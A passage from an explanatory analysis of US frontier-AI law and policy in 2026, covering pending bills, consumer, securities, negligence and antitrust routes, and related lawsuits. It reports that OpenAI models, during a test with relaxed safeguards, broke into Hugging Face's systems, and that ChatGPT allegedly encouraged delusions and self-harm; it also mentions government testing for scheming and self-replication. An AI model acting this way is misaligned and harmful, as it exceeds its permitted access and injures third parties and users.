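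Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than July's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* criticised the bill's threshold for government action (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and the fact that it would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. FRONTIER has much the same threshold and also gives Commerce the only emergency power, so neither feature makes Anthropic's bill the weaker one. The two features do show how much a developer can gain from a federal law that replaces the government's existing tools.

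### Why none of this is law

On 29 September, the day company leaders signed the accord, one senator's objection blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote only if no senator objects. After an objection, the bill's supporters need the Senate's leaders to give it time on the floor. Two weeks before the objection, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a floor vote on their AI bill.

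The two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, reproduced on Congress.wiki, suggests where mandatory reviews might lead. Officials would run a programme to test for behaviour such as scheming and self-replication, and use the results to recommend standards and possibly licensing.

The House has been no quicker. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. A narrower bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

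The administration is the other obstacle. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Duball called the September accord a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Two weeks before the accord, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves.

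The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which improves the bills' chances of getting a hearing and a vote. But overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any frontier AI law before 2029 probably needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

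### When a broken promise is deception

Regulators can already punish some broken promises under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The law doesn't require a company to promise anything about safety, but what it does tell customers has to be true.

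The commission used this power in 2012 against Google, which paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge concerned Google's claim to follow a voluntary advertising industry code. The commission could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A company's first offence usually leads only to an order, typically lasting 20 years, which turns the promise into a legal duty. The company can be fined if it then breaks the order.

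If a developer tells hospitals that an independent auditor tests its containment system every quarter, but no auditor has visited since March, the commission would have a strong case, because a hospital might well choose a supplier based on that claim. It would have almost no case against a company that promised to "prioritize research" on social risks and did little. The December promise that companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet in January is closer to the second example.

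The Federal Trade Commission does not appear to have sued a developer for breaking a promise about frontier safety. Its AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what products can do, such as its 2024 complaint that the security company Evolv had exaggerated how well its AI scanners found weapons in schools. It has also been scaling back enforcement. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing Trump's AI Action Plan. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps to lead the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies. He knows what they promised, but suing them would mean admitting that the administration's preferred method had failed.

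State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, which often allow fines for a first offence. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

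OpenAI says publicly that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In court, it can also dispute that the chatbot caused the harm. In an earlier private suit over a teenager's suicide, it argued that he had misused the product. It could also raise a free speech defence, but a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept one in May 2025, when she let most of a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed.

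The October suits are the most direct attempt so far to hold a developer to its safety claims, though they concern a product's effect on its users. If the states win their deception claims, the same legal theory would apply to a false claim about containment or outside audits.

### What a newly listed company risks

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for any materially false statement in its registration documents. Investors do not have to prove that the company knew the statement was false.

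The sums can dwarf any fine in a safety law. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in its base offering. If its documents had misdescribed its safety controls and the news pushed the price down to $73, buyers could claim up to

980 million × ($83 − $73) = $9.8 billion.

The company could reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall had other causes. Buyers also cannot claim anything for a fall that leaves the shares above the offer price of $83. On 4 December they stood about 45% above that price, according to Fortune, so a safety scandal would have to cut their value by nearly a third before buyers could claim damages under this section of the law.

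Investors who sue over what a company says after it goes public must usually prove that it misled them knowingly or recklessly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act against careless statements that a company makes while selling securities, and it has done so over claims about safety. After the first crash of a 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had found a safety problem with the aircraft's flight control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle SEC charges based on negligence.

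Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that mistakes by autonomous models could have real consequences. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the risks. They protect the company less if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Vague assurances carry even less legal risk for the company, because courts tend to dismiss phrases like "committed to safety" as too general for an investor to rely on.

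Securities law therefore requires listed developers to describe their safety practices accurately, but it doesn't require those practices to be cautious. A developer would meet its obligations by telling investors plainly that it had no outside safety auditor and no plans to hire one.

### Suits over the damage itself

A person injured by a careless company can usually sue for negligence, and voluntary standards can become evidence of what a careful company would have done. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts must have the final word on which precautions are required, because a whole industry might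 be slow to adopt a sensible one.

The case has two lessons for the accord's signatories. A developer that never sets up the controls its rivals have adopted will struggle to convince a jury that those controls are unreasonable. But adopting them will not guarantee a win, because a court can decide that the whole industry's precautions were too weak. Judges often compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would probably have prevented, much like comparing the cost of a month of testing with the losses it avoids.

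The class action over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a more specific law, California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The act lets the owner of a computer or data sue over unauthorised access that causes damage or loss. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that OpenAI broke the act.

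OpenAI's best defence may be that the act generally applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. Its models broke in during a test, and nobody at the company had told them to attack Hugging Face. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI chose to run powerful hacking models with relaxed safeguards, and that its staff had warned about security months earlier. The case may depend on whether that counts as knowing access, which is a new legal question.

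The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability on the grounds that its models acted autonomously, and Duball reports that they cite SB 53 in support. SB 53 gives private plaintiffs no right to sue, so they can use it only to support a claim under another law. Another California law, AB 316, helps them more. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

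The lawyers had filed the case by the end of September, and it is at an early stage. A win would matter well beyond Hugging Face, because it would make developers pay for damage to people who never agreed to be part of a test.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. She released it on 7 October, the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI draft would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. OpenAI's framework accepts liability for severe harms in principle, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it leaves others to write a workable standard.

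### The suit to stop frontier development

In the most ambitious lawsuit, Public Citizen and other non-profits are asking a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which Congress has not done. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

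California's Unfair Competition Law suits the purpose because it lets a court order a company to stop an unfair practice, and one test courts use weighs the harm of the practice against its usefulness. The executives' public statements that the risk is real make it hard for the defence to argue that it is imaginary.

The case has barely begun, and the plaintiffs look very unlikely to win an order stopping frontier development. They must show that they themselves lost money or property, though the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test with the staff time it spent responding to a practice. The companies can argue that a possible future disaster is not a present unfair practice. They can also ask the court to decline the case, which California judges may do when a ruling would require them to make complex economic policy, as a decision on halting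 an entire industry's research clearly would. The plaintiffs might gain more from the internal documents that the companies would have to hand over if the case went forward.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Some developers say they would accept a slower pace if their rivals did too. Agreeing to slow down together would be legally risky, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a successful plaintiff recovers three times its losses. Companies that agree on a common way to test models face fairly little legal risk, since courts weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it looks much more like an agreement to restrict supply.

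Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a national engineering society's rule that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court rejected this justification and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

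The companies have good defences. Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has not let such a case proceed on parallel behaviour alone. A company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did for 11 days that autumn, has not made an agreement either. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown. Subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or received less because of an agreement. The suit is at an early stage and may well fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients from discussing the pace of AI development with rivals.

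Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

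Altman is right about most of what the accord requires. A company can hire an auditor without a rival's consent, and companies can share news of a security flaw or agree on a test without discussing launch dates. General guidance, or a letter from the Justice Department about a specific plan, should be enough for these steps. But Amodei is right about a joint slowdown, because a sensible lawyer would not approve one based on general guidance alone. The leading companies could, however, use an exemption to hold back smaller competitors or protect their profits.

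There are two ways around this antitrust problem. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defence for approved agreements and, unlike most of the Act, is permanent. Alternatively, the government could set the limit itself, as the SAFE AI draft would allow, and companies would not be conspiring with one another by obeying it.

### Which route would move which task

Only a statute could permanently take the decision to release a model away from developers. Lawsuits are more likely to change who pays for harm. They don't require Congress to act, but courts normally hear a case only after the harm has happened. Deception and securities law mostly affect what companies say about their work. They may even discourage precise promises, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could be held liable for breaking.

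| Safety task | What the bills would change | What existing law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | SAFE AI would let government set it; FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standard | Courts can judge afterwards whether a company's precautions were reasonable |
| Testing | Private verifiers under FRONTIER and MONITOR, government evaluators under SAFE AI | Punish a company that lies about its tests |
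| Deciding on release | Government approval under MONITOR; a power to block under the other two | Very little, unless the November suit succeeds |
| Monitoring after release | Continuing checks by a verifier for the largest developers in July's FRONTIER Act | Punish false accounts of the monitoring |
| Responding to incidents | Emergency orders, and a required ability to shut a model down under the Lieu and Moran bill | Lawsuits after the event |
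| Paying for harm | Developers under SAFE AI, with easier claims under the CLAIM Act | Damages if the Hugging Face plaintiffs and others win |
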